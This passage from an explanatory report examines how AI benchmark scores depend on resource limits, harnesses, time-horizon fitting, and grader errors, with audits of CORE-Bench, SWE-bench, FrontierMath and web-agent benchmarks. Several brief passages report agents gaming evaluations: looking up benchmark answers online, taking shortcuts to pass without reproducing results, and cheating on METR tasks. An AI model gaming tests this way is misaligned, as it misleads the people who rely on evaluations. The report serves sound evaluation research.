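Infrastructure errors, such as these shutdowns, affected 5.8 percent of attempts under the strict limit, 2.1 percent with three times the recommended resources, and 0.5 percent with no limit. The pass rate did not change significantly between the first two settings, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway.

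With no limit, the pass rate was almost 4 points higher than at three times the recommendation. Errors fell by only 1.6 points over that range, so fewer crashes could explain less than half of the gain. The agent was also using methods that the tighter limits had ruled out. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing many software packages, which uses up the memory before they write any code, while others write the mathematics themselves and need far less memory.

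The pass rate was 6 points higher with no limit than under the strict limit, a statistically significant difference. More reruns under the strict limit would not have removed this difference. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the baseline memory raised the score by 1.54 points in a test of 227 problems with ten attempts at each.

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks guarantee each task a set amount of memory, shut it down only when it exceeds a higher limit, and publish both figures. Until they do, it advises skepticism about leads of less than 3 points. It also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, perhaps because busy servers respond more slowly, but it did not measure this. The main finding held for several Claude models, though Anthropic has not rigorously tested other companies' models.

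Benchmark developers have acted on this problem. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* describes repairs to 28 of the 89 tasks, including some whose limits were too tight for valid solutions to finish. The Terminal-Bench developers later used Anthropic's method to set the time, memory and processor limits for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

### Two harnesses, two scores

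Changing the harness can have a much larger effect than changing the memory. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9 percent with its Provider Adapter harness. The second harness uses features OpenAI designed to manage what stays in the model's context during a long game.

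Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 37 points, because the best and worst of Nitarach's 21 runs on a test of 50 problems were only 16 percentage points apart. Running the model several times with each harness and comparing the averages would check this directly.

Both scores can be correct because they measure different systems. The 99.9 percent shows what GPT-6 Astra can do with software suited to it, which is useful to anyone who can use that software. It should not be compared with another model's score on the Standard harness, because that model might also do better with its own tools. ARC Prize tries to use the same procedure for every test-taker, human or AI, so that nobody benefits from extra information or strategy. It therefore uses the 62.7 percent to compare GPT-6 Astra with other models.

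The leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists Claude Fable 5 twice, at 83.8 percent with the Claude Code harness and 80.5 percent with Terminus 2, each with a margin of 2.3 points. If those margins are 95 percent intervals and the runs are independent, the margin for the difference is about 3.3 points. This is the same size as the gap between the two scores, so chance could just about explain it. GPT-5.5 scores 83.2 percent with a third harness, which ranks it below Fable 5 with Claude Code but above Fable 5 with Terminus 2.

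### A score measured in hours

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, turns repeated passes and failures into a *time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It has four steps:

1. METR records or estimates how long each task takes a skilled person.
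2. The agent attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails.
3. A statistical program fits a curve for the probability of success, which falls as tasks get longer.
4. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

The curve is logistic in the logarithm of the time. If t is the time a person needs and h is the 50 percent horizon, it can be written as

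odds of success = (h/t)^c,

where the odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, and c describes how steeply success falls with length. At t = h the odds are 1, which means a 50 percent chance. An 80 percent chance means odds of 4, so

80 percent horizon = h / 4^(1/c).

The 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent one if c is 1 and a sixteenth if c is 0.5, so the same data can give very different headline figures. In late 2025, METR estimated a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the figures were 2 hours 42 minutes and 32 minutes. Opus therefore had the longer horizon at 50 percent but the shorter one at 80 percent. With these values, the two curves cross at tasks of about 46 minutes, where both models succeed about 75 percent of the time.

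The formula becomes unreliable far from the middle of the curve. For Opus 4.5, it gives a 99 percent horizon of under 7 seconds, a figure that depends almost entirely on the curve's assumed shape. Like a pass rate, a horizon is also an average over tasks, so it does not show how successes are spread across them.

These estimates are much less precise than reporting them to the minute suggests. For Opus 4.5, the 95 percent interval for the 50 percent horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR calculates its intervals by repeatedly resampling groups of related tasks, the tasks within each group and the attempts at each task.

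The estimates also change with the set of tasks and the fitting method. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a new set of tasks, which raised GPT-5's 50 percent horizon from 137 to 214 minutes although the model had not changed. In March 2026, METR corrected its fitting method, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent. The estimates can also depend on how METR counts attempts in which an agent cheated.

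In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a 50 percent horizon of at least 16 hours. It warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Locating the 50 percent point requires tasks that the model often fails, and too few of METR's tasks are long enough to make a model like Mythos Preview fail half the time.

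## Audits in which people check deterministic verdicts

Rerunning an agent shows how much its score varies, but it doesn't reveal mistakes that a deterministic grader makes every time. To find those, a person has to check whether the agent's work deserved its verdict. Researchers have recently done this for several well-known benchmarks and often found errors large enough to change the headline score.

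### How an audit works

A reviewer reads the instructions that the agent received, its output, and usually a log of its steps. The reviewer decides whether the output did what the instructions asked, then compares that judgment with the grader's verdict. If the two differ, the cause is usually one of three faults:

- **The key is wrong.** One question in CORE-Bench, a benchmark described below, asked for the highest value on a graph's vertical axis, but the key contained the lowest. A key like this rejects every right answer and accepts only agents that make the same mistake as its author.
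- **The matching rule or test is too strict.** It demands something that the instructions never mentioned, such as a particular number of decimal places.
- **The matching rule or test is too loose.** It checks only part of the task, so an unfinished or invalid solution can pass.

Reviewers also find tasks that nobody could complete, for example because a necessary dataset is no longer online. Failing such a task is not evidence against the agent, and changing the matching rule would not make the task possible.

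Some audits examine individual verdicts, while others examine whether a task's tests could grade any solution fairly. An audit of tasks can show that wrong verdicts are likely, but counting them requires the agents' actual outputs.

### CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce published scientific results. In the hardest version, the agent gets a paper's code and data, installs the required software, runs the code and answers questions about the results. A program compares the answers for the 45 tasks with a key.

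In late 2025, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard team reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42 percent with its own harness, CORE-Agent. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, and noticed that some answers seemed to have been wrongly marked as failures. The team checked his results by hand and published the outcome in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The project's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, gives the exact percentages, from which the number of passes can be calculated.

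| Harness | Verdicts | Passes | Tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | automatic | 19 | 45 | 42.2% |
| Claude Code | automatic | 35 | 45 | 77.8% |
| Claude Code | checked by hand | 42 | 44 | 95.5% |

Changing the harness added about 36 points, and correcting the verdicts added about 18. The team regraded eight tasks as correct, removed one that depended on a dead web link, and reported that two still failed. That makes eleven tasks, but the automatic grader had failed only ten, so one of the nine regraded or removed tasks must have already counted as a pass. The correction therefore cut the agent's failures from ten to two.

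The split between harness and grading is less clear than it appears in the table, because nobody corrected the CORE-Agent run by hand. Some of its 26 failures may also have been false rejections, so the true difference between the harnesses could be smaller or larger than 36 points. The benefit of using Claude Code also depended on the model. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 42 percent with Claude Code and 51 percent with CORE-Agent.

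*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) later reported a much smaller gap for Opus 4.5 on a corrected version of the benchmark. The model scored 82.1 percent with CORE-Agent and 89.7 percent with Claude Code, a difference of three tasks out of 39. The corrected version has different tasks, and the model used extended reasoning only with Claude Code, so the smaller gap does not prove that the original one was mostly a grading problem. The harness still mattered a great deal for some models, such as GPT-5.4, which scored 51.3 percent with CORE-Agent and 94.9 percent with OpenAI's Codex harness.

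The leaderboard shows a hand-checked score only for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code. That score, 95.5 percent, should not be compared with the 62.2 percent listed for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is still based on automatic verdicts.

### How the grader rejected correct numbers

CORE-Bench does not require an exact match for numbers. Its developers ran each paper's code three times and calculated a 95 percent *prediction interval*, a range that should contain the result of another run 95 percent of the time. The grader accepts any number in the interval

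mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n),

where n is the number of runs, s is the standard deviation of their results, and t is a constant from Student's t-distribution. For three runs, t is 4.30, so the interval extends about 5 standard deviations either way.

If three runs gave accuracies of 0.912, 0.913 and 0.914, then s was 0.001 and the grader accepted anything from 0.908 to 0.918. If all three runs gave 0.913, s was zero and the grader accepted only 0.913, so it was strictest when the paper's code was perfectly repeatable.

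Nadgir and colleagues describe a task in which the grader rejected a correct answer. The task asks for an accuracy, which the paper's code writes unrounded to a text file and shows rounded in a figure. The agent reported the number from the text file, but the answer key used the one from the figure. If the figure showed 0.913 and the file contained 0.91327, the agent would fail for giving the more precise answer.

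The first repair allowed a small tolerance at each end of the interval, using the default settings of a standard Python function. That covers tiny differences in how computers store numbers, but at 0.913 the tolerance is only about 0.00001, far too small to cover rounding. Nadgir and colleagues therefore added a rule that accepts an unrounded result when the key is rounded.

Other repairs dealt with answers that had more than one correct form. In one task, two plots showed the same quantity in different colors, and the question asked for the color of a line. In another, the paper's code produced three different p-values that fit the question. One grading error came from the difference between the word "True" and Python's built-in true value, which look identical when printed. The new program accepts all of these answers and is still deterministic.

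### Looking at passes as well as failures

Carlini and the leaderboard team had started by examining failures. For the corrected version, CORE-Bench v1.1, Nadgir and colleagues also looked for passes that agents had not earned. They used language models to search the logs for suspicious steps, then personally read the flagged logs and the logs of all failures.

The auditors found errors in 15 of the 45 original tasks. One had a wrong answer key, three had faulty or unclear questions, seven had grading errors, and four were impossible to complete reliably. They also found 20 tasks, including four of those 15, where an agent could get the answer without reproducing the paper. For example, one task asked for the label of the blue line in a plot, which an agent could guess from the plotting software's default color order. Another could be answered by counting rows in a data file.

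So more tasks had shortcuts than errors, although the first correction had only raised the score. An agent may do the work properly even when a shortcut exists, so the number of tasks with shortcuts is not the number of undeserved passes. But some of the 42 passes in the hand-checked score may have come from tasks with shortcuts.

Some answers in the key were not stable. One question asked which line in a plot was highest at a certain point, and the developers' three runs had all given the same answer. When several agents failed without any visible mistake, the developers ran the code twice more and found that the answer could change. Three matching runs are weak evidence of a fixed result, because a program that gives one answer 80 percent of the time and another 20 percent of the time will give three matching answers about half the time. In another task, the answer depended on whether the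 agent used Python 3.6, as the paper did, or Python 3.12 with newer libraries.

The developers missed most of these problems when the best agents scored about 20 percent, because those agents usually failed while installing software, before producing an answer that the grader could misjudge. As agents improve, they make fewer real errors, so correct answers that the grader wrongly rejects make up a growing share of the remaining failures.

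### Unfair tests in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to filter out SWE-bench problems with unfair tests or unclear descriptions. Software engineers chose its 500 problems from 1,699 in the original benchmark, with three experts examining each one.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports that many such problems remained. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems, and another team checked any fault they reported. OpenAI found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4 percent).

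OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. Unfair tests make a model fail, so they are more common in this group than in the benchmark as a whole. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4 percent of all 500. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI did not examine the other 362 in this audit. But o3 consistently solved those problems, so few of them are likely to have tests that reject most correct solutions.

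In 49 of the 138 problems, the tests required details of the code that the description did not specify. In one problem, the task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the original programmer chose and that does not appear in the description. A correct repair that uses another name causes an error before the tests can check anything.

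In another 26 problems, the tests checked for extra features. One problem describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but the original programmer had fixed three faults at once and the tests cover all three, so an agent that fixes only the described fault fails. OpenAI calls these tests "wide" and the ones that demand particular details "narrow". Both kinds are too strict. The remaining seven problems had other flaws.

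If the 82 problems were impossible for an agent that saw only the description, the highest possible score would be 83.6 percent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 percent. But some were possible for GPT-5.2, which solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered nearly impossible. The tests for one of these required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description did not ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it had learned of the parameter from the release notes of Django, the project the problem came from.

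A test that is too strict can favor a model that saw the original fix during training over one that solves the problem independently. This can reverse their ranking even if every verdict is reproducible.

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation.

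An automated filter first read the instructions, tests and attempted solutions for the whole public set and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks twice. In one review, AI agents ran tests and inspected the code several times, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five engineers examined each task. They had to form their own opinion from the problem, tests and reference solution before they could read the automated analysis.

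| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 731 |
| Why OpenAI selected tasks for review | o3 did not solve them consistently | an automated filter flagged them |
| Tasks reviewed closely | 138 | 286 |
| Faulty tasks found | 82 | 200 with AI agents, 249 by engineers |
| Share of reviewed tasks | 59% | 70% or 87% |
| Share of the whole benchmark | 16% | 27% or 34% |

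The 30 percent for Pro is a share of the whole benchmark, so it is comparable to the 16 percent for Verified, not the 59 percent, and only roughly, because OpenAI selected the tasks differently. The Pro estimate could be too low if the filter missed faulty tasks, or too high if reviewers were more inclined to find faults because the filter had already flagged every task they saw.

The two reviews disagreed most about loose tests. The AI agents gave loose tests as the fault in 4.1 percent of the benchmark's tasks (about 30), while the engineers chose them as the main fault in 9.4 percent (about 69). To notice a loose test, a reviewer must think of a wrong solution that would pass, which may be harder than seeing why a correct one failed.

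The model with the best reported score, 80.3 percent, passed about 587 tasks. By the AI-assisted count, about 170 tasks were broken in some way other than having loose tests, leaving 561. The model must therefore have passed at least 26 of the broken ones. It may have guessed what the tests required or remembered the original code, and some of the tasks may have been unfair but still possible. So subtracting every broken task from the total does not give a reliable maximum score.

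OpenAI has an interest in attributing its models' remaining failures to bad tests, because those models compete on both benchmarks. But the Verified audit also showed that OpenAI's models had seen some of the problems in training, which made their existing scores less impressive.

### Errors in a private answer key

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI. Agents submit a final answer, which a program checks. Because most of the problems and answers are private, outsiders cannot look for errors in the answer key as they did with GAIA's public grading program.

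On 12 June 2026, Epoch released a corrected version. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) records the changes:

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4, the hardest | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

This share covers the whole benchmark, unlike the 59 percent for SWE-bench Verified. The changelog does not separate wrong answers from faulty questions, so it does not show that 42 percent of the answer key was wrong. A wrong answer in the key makes the grader reject correct solutions. If the question is faulty, an agent may correctly solve a slightly different problem from the one the question's author intended.

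Epoch does not explain in the changelog how it found the errors either. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site, reports that Epoch carried out a systematic review with help from AI. A model could help by checking each written solution for a faulty step. Reviewers could also look for problems where several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key, much as repeated failures exposed the unstable answer in CORE-Bench. A mathematician would still have to check the solution, because models often make the same mistakes and their agreement alone would not prove the key wrong.

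Digital Applied, a consultancy, reports in *FrontierMath v2* (2026) that the corrections raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models largely unchanged, as one would expect if the errors affected most models about equally. The absolute scores from before the corrections were still misleading and are not comparable with later ones.

Keeping the key private prevented agents from looking up the answers, but it also meant that only people with access could find and correct these errors. The key's owner can reduce this problem without publishing it by letting a few independent mathematicians inspect it. Reviewing reports from developers whose strong models repeatedly fail the same problem would also help, although developers would learn something about the key from each confirmed error.

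### Tasks on websites and computers

Checking the final state of a website or computer, as OSWorld does, avoids some of the problems of comparing text, but the checking program has to recognize every acceptable final state, and there may be several.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examines 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks, using logs that include the agents' reasoning, actions and screenshots.

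| Benchmark | What the grader checks | Failures examined | False rejections | Broken tasks | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | final state of a computer | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | answers, web addresses and page contents | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | the same, with visual checks | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | records in business software | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | answers found on the open web | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
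| Total | | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

Of the 150 failures, 23 (15.3 percent; 95 percent interval, 10.4 to 22.0) were undeserved. In one WebArena task, an agent correctly listed five posts that each recommended a single book, but the program rejected the answer. One broken OSWorld task required the agent to report the battery level of a virtual computer that had no battery information. In AssistantBench, an agent looking for a restaurant encountered a search-engine error and then a test designed to block automated visitors.

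WorkArena's checks of database records produced no wrong failures in the 24 sampled cases. This is encouraging for program checks of this kind, but with so few cases, the true share of wrong failures could still be as high as about 12 percent.

The 15.3 percent is a share of failures, not the grader's false rejection rate, which is the share of *correct* outputs that it rejects. Suppose an agent scores 40 percent on 100 tasks and 10 percent of its 60 failures are false rejections. It actually completed 46 tasks, so the grader's false rejection rate is 6 out of 46, or 13 percent. If the agent scored 80 percent, the same share of failures would mean a false rejection rate of about 2 percent. Anyone using the correction formula needs to make this conversion first.

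Two models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, first labeled all 150 failures. Two groups of people then reviewed the 74 cases on which the models disagreed about the verdict or its cause, along with 30 on which they agreed. The groups gave the same label in 86 percent of these 104 cases. One group judged 20.2 percent of them to be undeserved failures, and the other 13.5 percent. Agreement was harder than it would be in a random sample because most of the cases were ones the models had disagreed on. For the other 46 failures, Dong and colleagues relied on the models' shared label without human review.

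The number of errors reviewers find also depends on the evidence they can see. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, GPT-5.5 found 8 false rejections instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10. If a benchmark saves only the final verdict, or only a text log, its errors may therefore be impossible to find later.

*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) reviews all 165 tasks in a shorter version of WebArena under six sets of test conditions, and measures false rejections in four settings that use GPT-5.5. Because it covers every task, it is less likely to miss a faulty one than an audit that samples old failures.

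### Repairing a deterministic grader

WebArena Verified tries to fix WebArena's verdicts while keeping them reproducible. According to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), the developers checked the tasks and reference answers, kept the grading deterministic, and put the benchmark's data under version control so that a score can be tied to an exact set of tasks and answers.

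The grader checks the agent's final response and a record of its interactions with the website. Dong and colleagues say its matching accounts for the type of answer and can treat different forms with the same meaning as equal. This is a form of quasi-exact match. A program might, for example, convert dates to a standard form before comparing them.

Reproducible verdicts do not guarantee that another team can reproduce the test. *Web$hell* (2026), a tool that gives agents access to websites, was tested on only 789 of WebArena Verified's 812 tasks because the other 23 needed a copy of Wikipedia that its developers could not download. Leaving those tasks out was reasonable, but the resulting score is not exactly comparable to one on the full set.

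Some valid solutions are hard to anticipate when writing a fixed rule. Anthropic gives an example from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved a booking problem in a creative way that the benchmark had not allowed for. Reviewers can add such a solution to the rule once they have seen it, but the new rule may also accept wrong solutions that look similar. The repaired grader therefore needs testing on wrong outputs as well as on the correct ones that led to the repair.

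### Audits that start from failures

An early version of τ-bench had the opposite fault and counted empty responses as successful, according to *CORE-Bench is solved*. This could happen because τ-bench's program checks the final database. If a customer asks for a refund that the rules forbid, the correct database is the unchanged one, so an agent that does nothing passes unless it also has to tell the customer something specific. An audit that examines only failures will miss this error because these responses are recorded as successes.

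Dong and colleagues looked only at failures and say they have no estimate of false acceptances. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified problems chosen because a model often failed them. The SWE-bench Pro audit looked for loose tests, but only among tasks that the filter had flagged. These audits give much better evidence that graders are sometimes too strict than that they are rarely too loose.

Reviewing only the failing verdicts can make a score less accurate. The lenient grader from the earlier example rejects 10 percent of correct outputs and accepts 30 percent of incorrect ones, so an agent with a true success rate of 60 percent gets a score of 66 percent. If reviewers reverse every false rejection but don't check the passes, the score rises to 72 percent, because the false rejections no longer offset some of the false acceptances.

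Logs can reveal undeserved passes that a grader would miss if it checked only the outcome. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that some agents looked up a benchmark's answers online instead of solving the tasks. It also reports that one harness for τ-bench leaked test data to the agent, and it excludes that harness from its results.

Auditors can avoid the bias by choosing outputs without looking at their verdicts. For its *Research Update* (2025), METR randomly picked one attempt at each of a set of coding tasks, had people judge whether the project could accept the code without substantial extra work, and compared their judgments with the test results. This can reveal both unfair failures and undeserved passes, although the reviewers applied a broader standard than the tests did. For example, code can work correctly and still be unacceptable because it lacks proper tests.

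A benchmark's owners can also review a separate random sample of passes, which is useful when an agent passes most tasks. If reviewers check 100 passes and find none undeserved, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3 percent of all passes are undeserved, provided they would recognize an undeserved pass. If they check only 20 and find none, that limit rises to about 14 percent.

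## Studies that put several graders on the same answers

A comparison study starts with a set of answers, rather than with suspicious verdicts as some audits do. Researchers label each answer correct or incorrect by a method they trust, usually human judgment, and then run several graders on the whole set. Because the set includes both right and wrong answers, the study can measure both false rejections and false acceptances.

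Most of these studies report *precision* and *recall*. Recall is the share of correct answers that the grader passes, so the false rejection rate is one minus recall. Precision is the share of passed answers that are correct, and it depends partly on the share of all answers that are correct. A grader that rejects 10 percent of correct answers and accepts 2 percent of incorrect ones has a precision of 98.5 percent if 60 percent of the answers are correct, but 83 percent if 10 percent are.

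### Rules for mathematical answers

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, collected 8,000 answers to problems from four mathematics datasets. GPT-4o labeled each answer by comparing it with the answer key. Two people graded a sample of 1,000 answers, including some to science questions, and agreed closely with GPT-4o (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.93).

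The table shows how many correct answers three rule-based graders rejected when a strong model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, wrote the answers. The Verl grader mostly compares text. The other two also interpret LaTeX, the code mathematicians use to typeset formulas.

| Dataset | Verl | Qwen-Math | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 8% | 5% | 5% |
| DeepScaleR | 14% | 6% | 6% |
| ORZ-Math | 11% | 6% | 5% |
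| Skywork-OR1 | 22% | 14% | 12% |
| WebInstruct-Verified (science and other subjects) | 65% | 42% | 53% |

False acceptances were rare. On every dataset, about 98 percent or more of each grader's passes were correct. The false rejections often involved answers written in different notation from the key. In one case, the key used a symbol for the number of ways to choose 4 items from n, and the model wrote out the formula, n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24. In another, the key was π/4 and the answer was 45°.

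*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) describes a case in which Math-Verify rejected a correct answer of one quarter because the model had used the LaTeX command that typesets fractions in a larger size.

The settings of a grader can matter as much as the choice of grader. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of grading errors in the training of language models. One audit it describes gave graders rewritten versions of the answer key that were certain to be equivalent. Four configurations accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of them, and two configurations of the same software library disagreed on 49.9 percent. To reproduce a score, another team therefore needs the exact settings as well as the library's name.

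The same audit found a grader that accepts answers off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more, as a tolerance of one part in 10,000 would. On AIMO 3, where answers go up to 99,999, such a rule would pass wrong answers.

Rules reject many more correct answers when the answers are equations or physical quantities. *StudyBench* (2026) applied rules to 6,720 answers from a small model, Qwen3-8B, then sent the rejected ones to a model judge. The rules passed 739 answers and the judge passed another 1,753, many of them rearranged equations or quantities written with a different unit or constant. The score was 11 percent with the rules alone and 37 percent with the judge added. *StudyBench* treats the judge as correct, so any wrong answers the judge accepted make the rules look worse than they are.

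Comparing two expressions can't settle some disagreements, because whether the expressions are equivalent depends on what the question leaves unstated. *AutoVerifier* (2026) tries to handle such cases with comparison logic that people can read and edit, and reports an average accuracy of 93.05 percent.

### Judges that have the key

A model judge with the key can recognize many of these variants. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduced IMO-Bench, a set of tests at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. For problems with short answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro compares the final answer with the key. Experts also graded 800 of these solutions. The judge rejected 8 of the 525 correct answers (1.5 percent) and accepted 1 of the 275 incorrect ones (0.4 percent), which lowered the overall score by 0.9 points. Because the sample had only 275 incorrect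 answers, the judge's actual rate of accepting incorrect answers could be as high as about 2 percent.

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) tested model judges on free-form answers to multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond with the options removed. Four models wrote the answers, and two people graded them against the answer key, using web searches and calculators where needed. When given the key, the best model judges agreed with a human grader about as well as the two people agreed with each other, and even a model with 4 billion parameters came close.

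This result covers 493 questions from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond that both people considered specific enough to have one correct answer. This filter removed more than half of the questions, which means many multiple-choice questions can't be converted this way without rewriting them or adding alternative answers to the key.

Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, collected 168 disagreements between the rule-based grader Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3, acting as a judge, about answers such as matrices, intervals and piecewise functions. People sided with o3 in 94 percent of them. The sample leaves out every answer on which both graders made the same mistake, so the remaining 6 percent is not o3's general error rate.

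A judge adds much less when the answers are whole numbers. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark of exam questions, GPT-5 and fixed rules gave the same verdict on 99.31 percent of 70,431 attempts. GPT-5 passed 351 answers that the rules failed and failed 132 that the rules passed. But the rules could extract a final answer from only 74 percent of the attempts at these questions and could not grade the rest.

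Gupta and Joshi cite a less accurate model judge that also had an answer key. On 500 mathematics problems, it accepted 33.6 percent of incorrect answers and rejected 16.2 percent of correct ones. At those error rates, an agent that truly succeeds 30 percent of the time would score 49 percent. A rule-based grader in the same study rejected 10.4 percent of correct answers and accepted no incorrect ones.

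Applying the rules first and sending only the rejected answers to a judge can reduce false rejections with little loss of precision. On Skywork-OR1, Huang and colleagues reduced false rejections from 12.3 to 2.4 percent by adding general-verifier, a small model trained for grading. Precision fell from 98.8 to 98.0 percent.

Matching against a key can also work for agents' longer reports. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can rediscover a published finding without seeing the paper. A model splits the agent's conclusion into individual claims and compares them with the published ones. When people checked this method on a third of the reference cases, its precision was 0.95 and its recall was 0.86.

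### Judges without a key

The same judge can be much less reliable without the answer key. Chandak and colleagues measured agreement with Scott's π, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On MATH problems, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.98 when it compared answers with the key and 0.72 when it judged their correctness on its own. These scores measure agreement with Math-Verify rather than with people, but unaided judges also did worse on the questions that people had graded. On those questions, over 80 percent of the mistakes by DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini were false acceptances.

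An unaided judge has to work out whether an answer is right, so it may miss mistakes it would make itself. Gupta and Joshi describe one such judge whose false acceptance rate rose from 32 to 83 percent as the models writing the answers got stronger. It also rejected 49 percent of correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6 percent for the easiest quarter.

An answer key doesn't always help. If the task is to draw a network that contains a loop, many networks are correct, and looking for a loop is easier than deciding whether the answer matches the one in the key.

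Proofs are a harder test of unaided judgment. IMO-Bench includes 1,000 proofs that experts sorted into four categories of roughly equal size, from incorrect to fully correct. Five models were asked to choose the category given only the problem and the proof. o3 was right 54 percent of the time, and the other four, including two advanced versions of Gemini, scored between 44 and 53 percent. Guessing would give about 25 percent. All five models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

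Luong and colleagues also built a proof grader that receives a reference solution and marking guidelines. Its average marks for 14 models correlated with the experts' at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. Each average covers 30 problems, so many errors cancel out, and the grader can be less accurate on single proofs than these correlations suggest. It sometimes missed major logical errors and marked down correct proofs that took an unusual route. Luong and colleagues therefore rely on human experts for their main results on proofs.

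### Marking exams with a rubric

Many tasks have a reference solution but no single correct answer. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) tested model judges on code from two university exams, one in computer vision with 570 students and one in machine learning with 1,038. Two people had independently marked every exam. The model judges normally received a rubric and a reference solution.

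On the computer-vision exam, the two human marks differed by an average of 2.61 points out of 35. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, differed from the average of the two by 1.64 points. This comparison favors the judge, because averaging two marks cancels some of their errors. If human errors are independent and normally distributed, a third, equally accurate human marker would differ from the average by about 2.3 points, and a perfect marker by about 1.3. In a fairer test, Habibullah and colleagues compared Gemini 3 Flash directly with a human marker, and it still did better.

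The judges were very sensitive to their instructions. Habibullah and colleagues added three sentences telling the judges to mark harshly, including "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." On the computer-vision exam, this raised the average error of 14 of the 17 open models to at least 8 points. Three of them gave almost everyone zero. GPT-5.5's average error rose from 2.43 to 4.43 points and Claude Opus 5's from 3.54 to 5.17.

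On the machine-learning exam, the same sentences made ten open models less accurate and seven others more accurate, because those seven had been marking too generously. Training five open models on about 3,900 marked answers made them almost insensitive to harsh instructions.

Removing the reference solution also changed the marks. Gemini Flash-Lite went from marking 1.78 points too low on average to 3.30 points too high, which fits Chandak and colleagues' finding that unaided judges are too lenient. However, one open model became more accurate without the solution.

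The human marks are an imperfect standard. Pairs of markers disagreed by an average of 0.85 to 3.55 points, depending on the pair, so a judge's apparent error depends partly on who marked the exam. Labels for mathematics also contain mistakes. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 16.4 percent of a set of supposedly wrong answers were correct.

A correct verdict counts as an error when the label is wrong, so some of the nine errors in IMO-Bench may be the experts' own. Labels from another model can instead hide a judge's errors. If a judge makes the same mistakes as GPT-4o, Huang and colleagues' comparison makes it look more accurate than it is.

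### GroundEval's checks on evidence

An agent can also give a correct answer without good grounds for it. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) replaces the model judge with fixed checks on what an agent searched for, opened and cited.

The test data describe a simulated company with 72 people and nine systems, such as email and Slack. There are 96 questions of three kinds:

- **Perspective:** could a particular employee have known something on a given date?
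- **Counterfactual:** would one event have happened without another?
- **Silence:** did something that should have happened fail to happen?

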